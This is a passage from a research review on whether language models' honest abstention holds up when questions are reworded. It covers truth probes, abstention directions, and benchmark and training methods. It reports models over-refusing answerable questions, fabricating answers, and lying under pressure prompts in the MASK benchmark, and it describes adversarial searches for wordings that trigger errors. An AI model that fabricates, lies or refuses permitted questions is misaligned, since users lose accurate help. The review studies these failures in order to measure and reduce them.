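| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles, same facts | 0.10 |
| Another exam dataset (MMLU) | 0.12 |
| Another exam dataset (MedMCQA) | 0.21 |

The loss of 0.10 can't come from the questions being new, because the 100 test questions also appeared in textbook style. The loss ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 across the four models and was largest for clinical notes. Mishra and colleagues found a similar pattern when another company's model rewrote the questions, and the probes also transferred to 84 questions written by members of the public.

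This is a transfer test, so it shows that the representation of these facts survives a change of style at least this well. Training a new probe for each style might recover some of the loss. The results may still be slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer for each style using that style's own test questions. Every version also ended with the same request to say whether the answer was correct, so the text nearest to where the probe read the model never changed.

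The task was also easier than recalling a fact, because the model only had to judge a proposed answer. The lighthouse question requires it to recall a name. A model could internally represent "Thomas Gearie was the first keeper" as true in every style and still fail to produce "Thomas Gearie" under some wordings of the question.

Other results suggest that truth probes detect more than surface wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers given only the words. On most of the datasets, the words alone predicted truth little better than chance. After training on statements about cities, the word classifier scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations, while the probes scored 96% and 99% on two Llama-2 models.

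But probes can still learn the wrong pattern. A probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, trained on statements that one number is larger than another, was right on just 7% of statements that one number is smaller than another. That is far below chance, so the probe had true and false almost entirely reversed, probably because swapping "larger" for "smaller" makes a true statement about the same two numbers false. The 70-billion-parameter model's probe scored 55%, close to guessing.

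Adding stock phrases to an answer seems to reduce a probe's performance only slightly. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested a probe for Qwen2-7B on answers that began with phrases such as "To be precise" and reports an AUC about 7% lower than the 0.998 the probe achieved on the original answers. However, 0.998 is the probe's score on its own training data, so some of the drop may come from the test questions being new. Adding a phrase to an answer is also a much smaller change than rewording a question.

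### A dramatic failure with a missing control

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. A probe then had to tell which copy a set of activations came from. The paper reports what looks like a far more serious failure, but the probe was not separating true statements from false ones within a single model.

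The probes had an AUC of at least 0.9997 on TruthfulQA, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of 106 held-out questions. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction the probes use depends heavily on how the questions are worded.

The paper doesn't report how the probes scored on those 106 questions in their original wording, so it's unclear whether paraphrasing caused the fall. Testing the probes on new questions probably didn't cause it, because in a separate check, keeping questions out of the probe's training data lowered the AUC by at most 0.02. But Zolfaghari warns that the copies in the paraphrase test may have had different training settings from those in the main experiment.

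That difference could matter a lot. Even copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty could be told apart almost perfectly, so further training itself leaves detectable traces. A probe that had learned the traces in one pair of copies might fail on another pair, however the questions were worded.

The pattern of scores also makes wording an unlikely explanation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.59 after synonym changes, 0.59 after changes to sentence structure, and 0.58 after translation into another language and back. If wording were the cause, the milder changes should have lowered the AUC less. For four of the five models, the main probe still scored at least 0.99 on different questions from MMLU, on subjects such as college physics. A probe that works on new subjects should also work when a word is replaced with a synonym. Until someone runs the missing control, this result is not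 good evidence that a model's internal signal depends on wording.

### Do different reasons to abstain share one signal?

A model might have no answer because it lacks the fact, the question is ambiguous, or the question rests on a false premise. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a shared signal in Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They built matched pairs such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. They averaged the difference in activations over 64 pairs to get a direction for ignorance, and found directions for ambiguity and harmful requests in the same way.

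They measured the overlap between two directions *a* and *b* by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

This measure is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.19 for ignorance and harm, 0.16 for ignorance and ambiguity, and 0.09 for ambiguity and harm. Random directions in a space of this size would typically score about 0.02, so the overlap is probably real, but it is small.

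The small overlap still affected the model's behaviour. When asked who played a fictional character in a real film, the model didn't recall the character. After the researchers subtracted the harm direction from its activations, it named an actress who doesn't exist. So a change meant to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests could also make it fabricate more.

Itai and colleagues also tried the more common method of taking answerable and unanswerable questions from separate datasets. Directions found that way had less effect on abstention than directions from matched pairs, perhaps because they also reflected differences in style between the datasets. But the test questions were built the same way as the matched pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a direction found with one set of wordings works with others.

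In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) likewise found no universal signal. They adjusted abstention-related features inside a model that reads images and text. The adjustment worked best when the question didn't fit the image or the answer options didn't fit the question, and less well when the right answer was missing from the options.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) distinguishes whether a question has an answer from whether the model's answer is right, which a single confidence score mixes together. In Gemma 2 2B, the standardised probability of the answer's words averaged 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. It separated right answers from wrong ones, but not wrong answers from unanswerable questions. A probe for answerability averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it identified unanswerable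 questions but did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

The lighthouse question has an answer in the county archive, so a signal for answerability would not lead a model to abstain. The model needs a signal for whether it knows the answer. Probes could predict whether models' answers would be right, but much less well in the two smallest models (AUCs of 0.59 and 0.64) than in the three larger ones (0.80 to 0.88).

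Wagner's results also show how easily a probe can benefit from surface cues. The table gives AUCs for predicting answerability across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. SelfAware takes its answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources. CREPE contains real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false premise.

| Source of the answerability score | SelfAware | CREPE |
|---|---|---|
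| Probe on internal activations | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |
| Words of the question alone, without a model | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Classifier using the probabilities of the answer | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |

On SelfAware, a simple word count achieves most of the probe's performance, so the near-perfect AUC is weak evidence about what the model knows. CREPE is a fairer test, and the AUC of 0.7 there is well above chance but not strong. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the best cut-off would sort only about 64% of an evenly mixed set correctly.

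A probe trained on SelfAware still reached 0.65 to 0.70 on CREPE, although the two datasets contain very different kinds of question, so part of the signal must be more general than the vocabulary of one dataset. However, Wagner did not measure whether rewording a question changed its score.

### The familiar-name mechanism

Research on how models recognise names gives a more specific prediction about paraphrases. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a group of features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, that by default push it to say that it can't answer. When a question names someone the model knows well, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, features for known names suppress that default and the model answers. When the name is unknown, such as "Michael Batkin", the default stays in place.

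The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they switched on the "known answer" features for Michael Batkin, the model quite consistently claimed that he plays chess. Even without this intervention, recognising a name can switch off the default when the model knows nothing else about the person, leading it to make something up.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) found similar directions for known and unknown names. Adjusting these directions could make a model refuse questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones.

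If this mechanism controls whether a model abstains, changing the name in a question should matter more than rewording the rest. "Who was the first keeper at Orran Point?" and "Name the first person to keep the light at Orran Point" contain the same place name, so they should produce about the same familiarity. Replacing "Orran Point" with an older name for the headland, or with a description of where it stands, could change whether the model abstains, even if the user means the same lighthouse.

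The mechanism also predicts more flips between answering and abstaining for half-familiar names. Suppose, for illustration, that the default push to abstain has a strength of 1, familiarity subtracts *k*, and the rest of the wording adds or subtracts up to 0.1. The model abstains if the total is above zero.

| Name | Familiarity *k* | Range of the total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 3 | −2.1 to −1.9 | Always answers |
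| Unknown | 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.9 | Always abstains |
| Half-familiar | 0.95 | −0.05 to 0.15 | Depends on the wording |

In this example, the outcome for the half-familiar name changes with the wording even though familiarity stays the same. A flip in the outcome therefore doesn't prove that the internal signal has changed much.

The mechanism fits the earlier finding that models readily accept invented names that look real, but the studies behind that finding compared different kinds of names and didn't look inside the models. Paraphrases of SimpleQA questions would usually keep the names, yet GPT-4o's outcomes on them were often mixed. Either many of those names were near the threshold between answering and declining, or something besides familiarity affected the outcomes. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts.

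### Is the signal stable but ignored?

Wagner's experiment with false premises is the best evidence that a model can contain a useful signal without using it. Under an ordinary prompt, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises from CREPE, although a probe detected such premises with an AUC of 0.73. When the prompt told the model to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound ones.

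Wagner then used the probe to choose which questions got the extra instruction. The model now challenged 42% of false premises and 14% of sound ones. With equal numbers of each, the share of challenges aimed at a false premise rose from 56% to 75%. This is a real improvement, though smaller than the tripling the paper claims, and it came from information already inside the model.

The medical results count against a strong version of this explanation. When Mishra and colleagues asked the models whether an answer was correct, the probability of "Yes" was about as informative as the probe. So a model's output can reflect its internal signal when the prompt asks for a judgment, even if an ordinary answer doesn't. Ling and colleagues propose a late-layer override, but they never varied the wording of a question, so their proposal doesn't settle the matter.

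A direct test would use questions that a model declines to answer in some wordings and invents answers to in others. Researchers would apply one probe, trained on other questions, to every paraphrase. If the probe's scores stayed the same across paraphrases, the fault would lie in how the model uses the signal. If the scores changed with the model's behavior, the signal itself would depend on the wording. No one appears to have published this test.

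The evidence so far better supports the view that models have a fairly stable internal signal but use it poorly in ordinary answers than the view that the signal disappears under paraphrase. That evidence is modest, because it combines a style test on medical statements with a separate test on false premises, all in models with at most 14 billion parameters. The signal is also imperfect, and a change of style can lower its AUC by 0.1, which is enough to alter some decisions near a threshold.

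## How should consistency of intent be tested?

A consistency test needs matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, because a model that replies "I don't know" to everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

The problem matters in practice because some current models are close to this extreme or its opposite. In the Arctic test by Wilcox and colleagues, ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63.0% of questions when the right answer was among the options and on 74.1% when it wasn't. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained on 0.0% and 1.5%. A model that knows the answer should respond when it is among the options and abstain when it isn't. Terra did both on 1.5% of questions. Astra did both on at least 11.1% (74.1% − 63.0%) and at most 37.0%, the share it answered when the right answer was available. The published rates don't show how often Astra abstained on both versions of the same question, which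 would narrow that range, so a test has to score each pair of versions together.

### Three imaginary models

Suppose a tester gives a model this invented passage: "The Orran Point light was first lit in 1847. Its first keeper was Thomas Gearie." The tester then asks for the first keeper, whom the passage names, and for the second keeper, whom it doesn't. The two questions form a matched pair. Each has five wordings, and three imaginary models reply to all ten:

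- The always-abstaining model says "I don't know" every time.
- The keyword model says "I don't know" if the question contains the word "know", and otherwise gives a name.
- The intent model gives the name if the passage contains it, and otherwise says "I don't know".

In each cell below, the first reply is about the first keeper and the second reply is about the second keeper.

| Wording | Always-abstaining | Keyword | Intent |
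|---|---|---|---|
| "Who was the … keeper?" | abstains, abstains | answers, answers | answers, abstains |
| "Name the … keeper." | abstains, abstains | answers, answers | answers, abstains |
| "Which person was the … keeper?" | abstains, abstains | answers, answers | answers, abstains |
| "Tell me who the … keeper was." | abstains, abstains | answers, answers | answers, abstains |
| "Do you know who the … keeper was?" | abstains, abstains | abstains, abstains | answers, abstains |

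Plain consistency is the share of replies that match the most common outcome for their question. The joint score is stricter. With *A* for the wordings of the answerable question and *U* for those of the unanswerable one,

$$J = \prod_{a \in A} \text{answers}(a) \times \prod_{u \in U} \text{abstains}(u)$$

Each factor is 1 if the model does what it should and 0 if it doesn't, so a single lapse makes the score for the pair 0.

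| Score | Always-abstaining | Keyword | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain consistency | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Right decisions | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint score | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Plain consistency doesn't distinguish the always-abstaining model from the intent model. The joint score does, but it is zero for both the keyword model and the always-abstaining model. A tester who reports both measures can distinguish all three models.

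The joint score derives from *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), in which a model scores only if it is right on every example in a set of slightly altered examples. Hasanov and colleagues also use a less strict measure, the harmonic mean of a model's success rates on answerable and unanswerable questions. In the example it gives 0%, 32% and 100%, so it separates all three models by itself. But a model that tossed a coin before each reply would get about 50%, well above the keyword model, while its chance of passing the joint test is one in 1,024. The harmonic mean can also rise when one of the two success rates falls. When Hasanov and colleagues adjusted their model, the harmonic mean rose from 35.2% to 38.7%, even though accuracy on answerable questions fell from 37.5% to 31.5%.

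The joint score is so strict that it is hard to interpret on its own. If a model makes the right decision in 90% of its replies and its mistakes fall at random, it will pass 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of pairs with ten wordings in all. It could pass 90% if the mistakes are concentrated in a few pairs, or none if each pair contains one mistake. *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?* (2023) therefore compares a model's consistency with the scores that are possible at its level of accuracy.

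A model can also pass a single pair for the wrong reason. One that abstains whenever the word "second" appears would pass this pair. To detect that, the tester needs another passage that names the second keeper and leaves out the first.

### Step 1: choose the pairs

*Load-Bearing Context* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks constructed their unanswerable questions independently of any answerable ones, so a model can tell the two groups apart by topic or style. The study creates each of its own unanswerable puzzles by deleting one example from a solvable puzzle. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) instead keeps the passage the same and changes the question. It has 800 pairs, with at most three from any Wikipedia article, and includes an answerable question only if the passage still contains the answer after being cut to 150 words.

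Deleting text from the passage is the better method for testing paraphrases, because the tester can use exactly the same wordings for the answerable and unanswerable versions of a question. If there is no passage, the tester has to make a small edit to the request instead. For example, one of the coding requests written by Dasu and colleagues is for software that guarantees agreement between computers even if one crashes and messages can take any length of time, which is mathematically impossible. The solvable version allows the software to use time limits.

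The tester also needs questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, like the original lighthouse question. Wagner found that these require a different internal signal than questions with no answer, so a model could handle one kind well and the other badly. A suitable twin would ask the same thing about a famous lighthouse.

The tester should use one set of replies to find out what the model knows and another to score it. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, however it is worded. If the tester keeps the question because the first reply was right, about half of the later replies will be wrong, and the tester will mistakenly attribute those errors to the rewording.

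### Making a question unanswerable by degrees

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) built *RefusalBench* from 100 questions, each with a passage, that all the leading models in their study answered correctly. Language models then altered the question or the passage, following one of 176 instructions that cover six kinds of flaw, including ambiguity, contradiction and missing information. Each kind has three levels of severity. A careful reader can still answer after a low-level change, but the model should refuse after a medium or high one.

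One low-level ambiguity change is to ask for the "rate" on student loans when the passage gives only an interest rate. A medium-level change is to ask what colour the seal is when the passage mentions both a grey seal in a harbour and a red wax seal on a document.

The low level shows which models abstain too readily. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but refused 62.8% of those it should have answered. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the figures were 21.5% and 17.8%. On average, refusals rose by 47 percentage points between the low and medium levels, compared with 5 points when Wilcox and colleagues removed the right answer. The rise was probably larger in *RefusalBench* because the flaw in each question is visible in the prompt, whereas in the Arctic test a model had to know the finding to notice that it was missing. Muhamed and colleagues also gave the models a list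 of acceptable reasons for refusing.

Four models wrote the changes, and a change was kept only if all four approved it. An expert then approved 93.1% of a sample of 180, and 88.3% in a harder version with ten passages per question. Some of the published examples are still doubtful. In one high-level case, the passage is "The dog the cat the rat bit chased ran away", the question is what the dog did, and the expected reply is a refusal. The sentence is hard to read but has only one meaning, so a model that correctly answers that the dog ran away loses a point.

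The levels alone don't test paraphrasing, because low-level and medium-level changes usually alter different things. A tester would also have to add several wordings of each altered question.

### Step 2: write and check the wordings

The pipeline that Faghih and colleagues used is a good starting point, but the model that checks the paraphrases should not be the one that wrote them. They used GPT-4.1-mini both to write the paraphrases and to make the first check of their meaning. In *RefusalBench*, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own changes but only 82.1% of those written by other models, though Claude 4 Sonnet was harsher on its own work.

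If the prompt offers an option to abstain, the tester should reword that option too. When Hasanov and colleagues did this, their method improved the harmonic mean by 3.3 to 3.6 points under every phrasing, so the improvement didn't depend on the word "Unanswerable".

It also helps to try the wordings on spare questions before finalizing them, and to use more than one model. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, the faulty messages mostly caused trouble when they invoked friends or feelings, but for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, it was mainly when they invoked authority. A trial on a single model could have missed some of these faults.

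### Step 3: ask each wording several times

Repeated replies to the same wording separate noise from the effect of rewording. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out how many are worth collecting. If the variance of a single reply's score around the question's true average is σ², averaging *K* replies reduces it to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

Collecting more replies to each question doesn't reduce the variance that comes from which questions are in the test. In Miller's example, where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two replies per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third compared with one reply. Four replies cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. After about four replies per question, the tester's money is better spent on new questions.

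Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, and gives an example in which temperature zero triples the variance between questions. Testers who want to know what users will see should use the same settings as those users.

### Step 4: label the outcomes

A test should at least distinguish correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. It should also have separate labels for hedged answers, objections to the question and missing replies. In Dasu and colleagues' study, MiniMax-M3 used its whole output allowance on reasoning for 28 of 361 requests and never gave an answer. When the judge model was given an empty reply and a note explaining that the task was impossible, it often recorded a refusal. Dasu and colleagues therefore added a fixed rule for empty replies, so that a model that got stuck would not appear honest.

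On 138 replies that people had also labelled, their judge correctly labelled 42 of 45 fabrications and labelled the other three as refusals. That is accurate enough to estimate an average, but a joint score over ten wordings needs ten correct labels, so people should recheck the replies that decide whether a pair passes.

### Step 5: report flips, averages and intervals

A change between "I don't know" and any answer is an abstention flip, and a change between a right and a wrong answer is an accuracy flip. Testers should report the two rates separately because they measure different faults. Suppose two models each change outcome on 20% of paraphrase sets. One switches between the right answer and a wrong one, and the other between "I don't know" and an invented answer. A combined flip rate would make them look equally honest. Testers should also split abstention flips by whether the answer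 was right, since a switch from "I don't know" to the correct answer may only be a failure of recall. If a model states its confidence, testers can compare those confidence levels across wordings that lead to the same answer.

For each kind of failure, the tester should report the average failure rate over all wordings and the share of pairs with at least one failure. That share depends on the number of wordings, so it can't be compared directly between a test with five wordings and one with ten.

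Both figures need intervals that allow for replies to the same pair being related. Miller's clustered standard error does this. With $s_{i,c}$ for the score of reply *i* in cluster *c* (here, a pair), $\bar{s}$ for the overall average and *n* for the number of replies, it is approximately

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Bigl(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Bigr)^2}$$

Within a cluster, deviations from the average largely cancel out if the replies are unrelated, but add up if the replies tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a test has 200 pairs with ten replies each, and 80% of the replies are right. The ordinary standard error, which treats every reply as independent, is 0.9 points. If the ten replies to each pair are always all right or all wrong, the true standard error is 2.8 points, as if there had been only 200 replies. Miller found a clustered standard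 error of 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the ordinary formula, on a set of mathematics problems translated into ten languages, which is fairly similar to a paraphrase set. The software library *evalci* (2026) calculates confidence intervals that account for clustering.

Wilcox and colleagues got the same protection by resampling whole questions, keeping both versions and all three replies together. Their results also suggest how large a test should be. With 194 questions, the 11.1-point rise in Astra's abstentions had an interval of 5.7 to 16.6 points and was clearly real. A 3.9-point rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash was not significant after they corrected for testing eight models.

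### Establishing what a model believes

Matched pairs show whether a model abstains when it should, but not whether it contradicts something it believes. Testing for contradiction requires establishing the belief first. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues wrote each fact, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, as a statement with a gap. A judge model reads every reply and fills the gap with the value given in the reply, and a program compares the values.

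MASK uses three identical neutral questions and, for yes-or-no statements, adds two indirect questions about related details. A belief counts only if all the answers agree. The three repeats mainly detect noise, so only the indirect questions test whether the belief holds when the question is asked differently, and MASK doesn't use them for numerical facts. A stricter version would replace the repeats with paraphrases.

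That would leave more cases in which the model has no belief, and the scoring already rewards those. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13.1% of cases, the lowest rate of the models listed, but it was openly honest in only 13.9%. In the other 73% it was evasive or had no stable belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% and was openly honest in 47.6%. The main honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so Llama ranks first. Plain consistency favours a model that always abstains for much the same reason. When Ren and colleagues exclude the no-belief cases, the tendency of larger models to lie more is weaker. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) likewise uses a normalised score, on which gpt-oss-120b reached 88.3% and most other models were around 45%.

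MASK's labels are better for comparing models than for judging single replies. They agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) found low agreement between MASK's labels and those of a judge that read the whole conversation. The judge often recorded a lie where MASK recorded honesty. A study of flips depends on the label of each reply, so it would need more careful grading than MASK provides.

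### Searching for the worst wording

Testers can also look for wordings that make a model fail. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write paraphrases that cause errors. In a first stage it learned to keep the meaning while varying the wording. In the second, it reworded questions that another small model had answered correctly, and that model answered again. The reward was

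$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + d + e & \text{if the meaning is unchanged and the new answer is not fully right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *d* is higher for paraphrases that differ more from the others in their batch, and *e* is 1 for a partly right answer and 2 for a wrong one. A judge model determined whether the meaning had changed.

Yu and colleagues then took questions that each tested model had answered correctly and measured how often a paraphrase with the same meaning led to a wrong answer. Their worst-of-five rate counts a question as a failure if at least one of five paraphrases does so. These are the results for simple factual questions:

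| Model | One paraphrase | Worst of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% |

If errors had been equally likely on every question, GPT-5's worst-of-five rate would have been about 41%. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that its errors are concentrated on certain questions.

The special training helped less than it appears to. On TruthfulQA, with Qwen2.5-7B answering, one paraphrase caused an error 30.3% of the time before training and 45.5% after. But the share of paraphrases that kept the meaning also rose, from 65% to 87%. Dividing the error rates by those shares gives roughly 47% before training and 52% after, so most of the gain came from producing more valid paraphrases. With Llama 3.1 8B answering, the gain in difficulty was larger, about 10 points. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger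 model with no special training, caused errors 50.8% of the time when given the same instructions, which ask for confusing features such as double negatives and archaic language.

Search also tends to find paraphrases that slightly change the question but still pass the judge's meaning check. These are likely to earn a high reward because the old answer no longer fits. The judge passed 87% of the paraphrases of TruthfulQA questions, while people passed 83% of a sample. The gap is small, but faulty paraphrases are probably overrepresented among the apparent errors.

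The results don't measure honesty directly either. In one published case, the model switched from "Spanish" to "unknown", and this counted as an error just as an invented answer would. The same method could test honesty if it started from questions a model declines to answer and rewarded only paraphrases that made the model invent an answer.

Searching for a wording that makes a model fail can show that a failure exists, but it can't estimate how often ordinary users will encounter it. Suppose that 1% of the ways people might ask about the first keeper lead a model to invent a name. A search through 500 wordings will almost certainly find at least one that does (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 99.3%), yet a user who asks once still has a 1% chance of getting an invented name. Finding the failure is useful to a developer who wants to fix it or who expects people to provoke it deliberately. To estimate the 1%,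 the tester needs to sample from the wordings people actually use.

Taking the worst of several replies also raises the failure rate when the wording stays the same. Ren and colleagues ran each of their pressure prompts ten times and counted a lie if any run contained one. GPT-4o's lying rate rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 26.6% to 42.1%. Yu and colleagues limited this problem by turning off random sampling. Where that isn't possible, the worst-of-five rate across paraphrases needs to be compared with the worst-of-five rate when the original question is repeated.

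## Which methods make honest behaviour follow the intent?

The most promising approach is to train a model on many wordings of each question, with a reward that is higher for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer. No one appears to have tested that combination on new wordings of factual questions. Researchers who trained for consistency mostly didn't measure abstention, and those who trained for abstention mostly tested it on new questions rather than new wordings of the same question.

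### Sampling answers across paraphrases

A developer can estimate a model's uncertainty without training the model by asking it a question several times and seeing how much the answers vary. If the model names Mackay as the first keeper all six times it sees the same wording, it looks certain. But six different wordings might produce Mackay twice, Gearie twice and two other names, and repeating one wording would not reveal that variation.

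Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this idea on GPT-3.5 and two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, using 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They sampled a fixed number of answers per question and varied how many wordings of the question they used to get them. Their score, an AUC, is the chance that the answers vary less on a question the model gets right than on one it gets wrong. They call this calibration, but it doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

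| Answers sampled from GPT-3.5 | AUC, TriviaQA | AUC, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 1 to each of 6 wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 to one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 2 to each of 6 wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

Six answers, one to each of six wordings, were at least as informative as twelve answers to one wording. Varying the wording didn't lower accuracy, whereas raising the temperature improved the AUC but made the answers less accurate.

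Cox and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty comes from wording. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then split the variance of these lists in the same way as a noise study:

$$\text{share due to wording} = \frac{\text{variance between wordings}}{\text{variance between wordings} + \text{variance within wordings}}$$

With two wordings of each question and six answers to each wording, the share on TriviaQA was 38% for the chat version of Llama 2 and 34% for the base version. They calculate that noise alone would give about 17%, and conclude that training a model as an assistant makes it more sensitive to wording.

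These shares are probably too high. To avoid dividing by zero, the formula adds a small constant, which gives a share of 50% to any question whose answers don't vary. If half the questions were like that and the rest showed only noise, the average would be 33% even if wording had no effect. The AUC is better evidence for their conclusion. Spreading twelve answers over six wordings raised it from 0.792 to 0.836 for the chat version, but only from 0.875 to 0.881 for the base version.

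A system could use this method to abstain honestly, by paraphrasing each user's question, comparing the answers and abstaining when they disagree. Since different wordings of a question would lead to similar sets of paraphrases, the decision should depend less on the user's wording. Cox and colleagues didn't test this rule, and it would fail whenever the model invents the same name for every paraphrase.

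*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related weakness in OpenVLA, a robot-control model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each version tested had learned its tasks from just ten instructions. On one set of tasks, the robot completed 85.6% with the original instructions but 47.6% with a paraphrase. When it considered three paraphrases at each step and took the most typical of the three proposed actions, it completed only 53.2%.

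Their explanation separates two kinds of error. Let $b_k$ be the error that wording *k* causes consistently and $\varepsilon_k$ the random error. The average of *K* proposed actions then has an expected squared error of

$$\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k \Bigr\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_k \mathbb{E}\lVert \varepsilon_k \rVert^2$$

Pooling a model's answers over more wordings reduces random error, but not an error that the wordings share. So if most wordings of the lighthouse question make the model likely to invent a name, pooling its answers won't produce an "I don't know".

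### Having the model rephrase the question first

Faghih and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which each model wrote several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question and then answered the question in the same reply. They report that six of the seven models improved, because those six gave more right answers, but the full results are much less favourable to honesty.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
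|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 4.0% → 5.8% | 39.2% → 54.0% | 56.7% → 40.2% | 9% → 10% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 1.0% → 2.0% | 3.7% → 10.8% | 95.3% → 87.2% | 21% → 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |
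| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% | 5% → 5% |

GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one, and Qwen-3 8B gave more than 20. GPT-4o instead abstained more, giving fewer right answers and fewer wrong ones. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o improved.

The extra right answers fit the view that rewording can help a model retrieve a fact. But most of the lost abstentions became errors, so the method mainly made five of the models more willing to answer. The table counts outcomes rather than flips, so it doesn't show whether the models became more consistent.

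### Training on paraphrases

Paraphrase augmentation changes the training data and leaves the training method alone:

1. Take a training question and the reply the model should learn.
2. Write several paraphrases and check that they keep the meaning.
3. Pair every paraphrase with the same reply.
4. Train on all of them, but set aside some wordings for testing.

This weakens a surface cue by making it useless for predicting whether to abstain. For example, if the model knows the names of some lighthouse keepers and not others, questions that begin "Do you know who" and questions that begin "Name the" should each be answered sometimes with a name and sometimes with "I don't know".

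The best-controlled evidence again comes from robots. Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on 210 paraphrases of its ten instructions and gave a control model the same amount of extra training on the original wording.

| Further training | Original instruction | Paraphrases | New phrasings | Instruction for another task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 2.4% |
| Original wording only | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% | not reported |
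| Paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% | 2.8% |

Training on paraphrases almost eliminated the loss from rewording, even on phrasings the model had never seen. The control shows that extra training alone didn't cause this. The last column serves as a matched pair, because the robot is given the instruction for a different task. A robot that follows instructions should then fail at the original task, and the trained robot still did, so the model hadn't become consistent by ignoring its instructions.

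One of the researchers judged that 32% of the paraphrases in the evaluation changed the task, but excluding them left the measured losses about the same. A bigger limitation is that a model trained on ten fixed sentences has far more to gain from new wordings than an assistant trained on millions of varied requests.

### Penalising disagreement

A developer can also penalise differences between paraphrases directly. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, did this with a model that watches a robot and rates its progress towards a written goal from 1 to 5. The same robot behaviour should get the same rating however the goal is worded. With $R_\theta(\tau, g_k)$ for the rating of behaviour *τ* under wording $g_k$, they minimised

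$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\, \text{Var}_k\bigl[R_\theta(\tau, g_k)\bigr]$$

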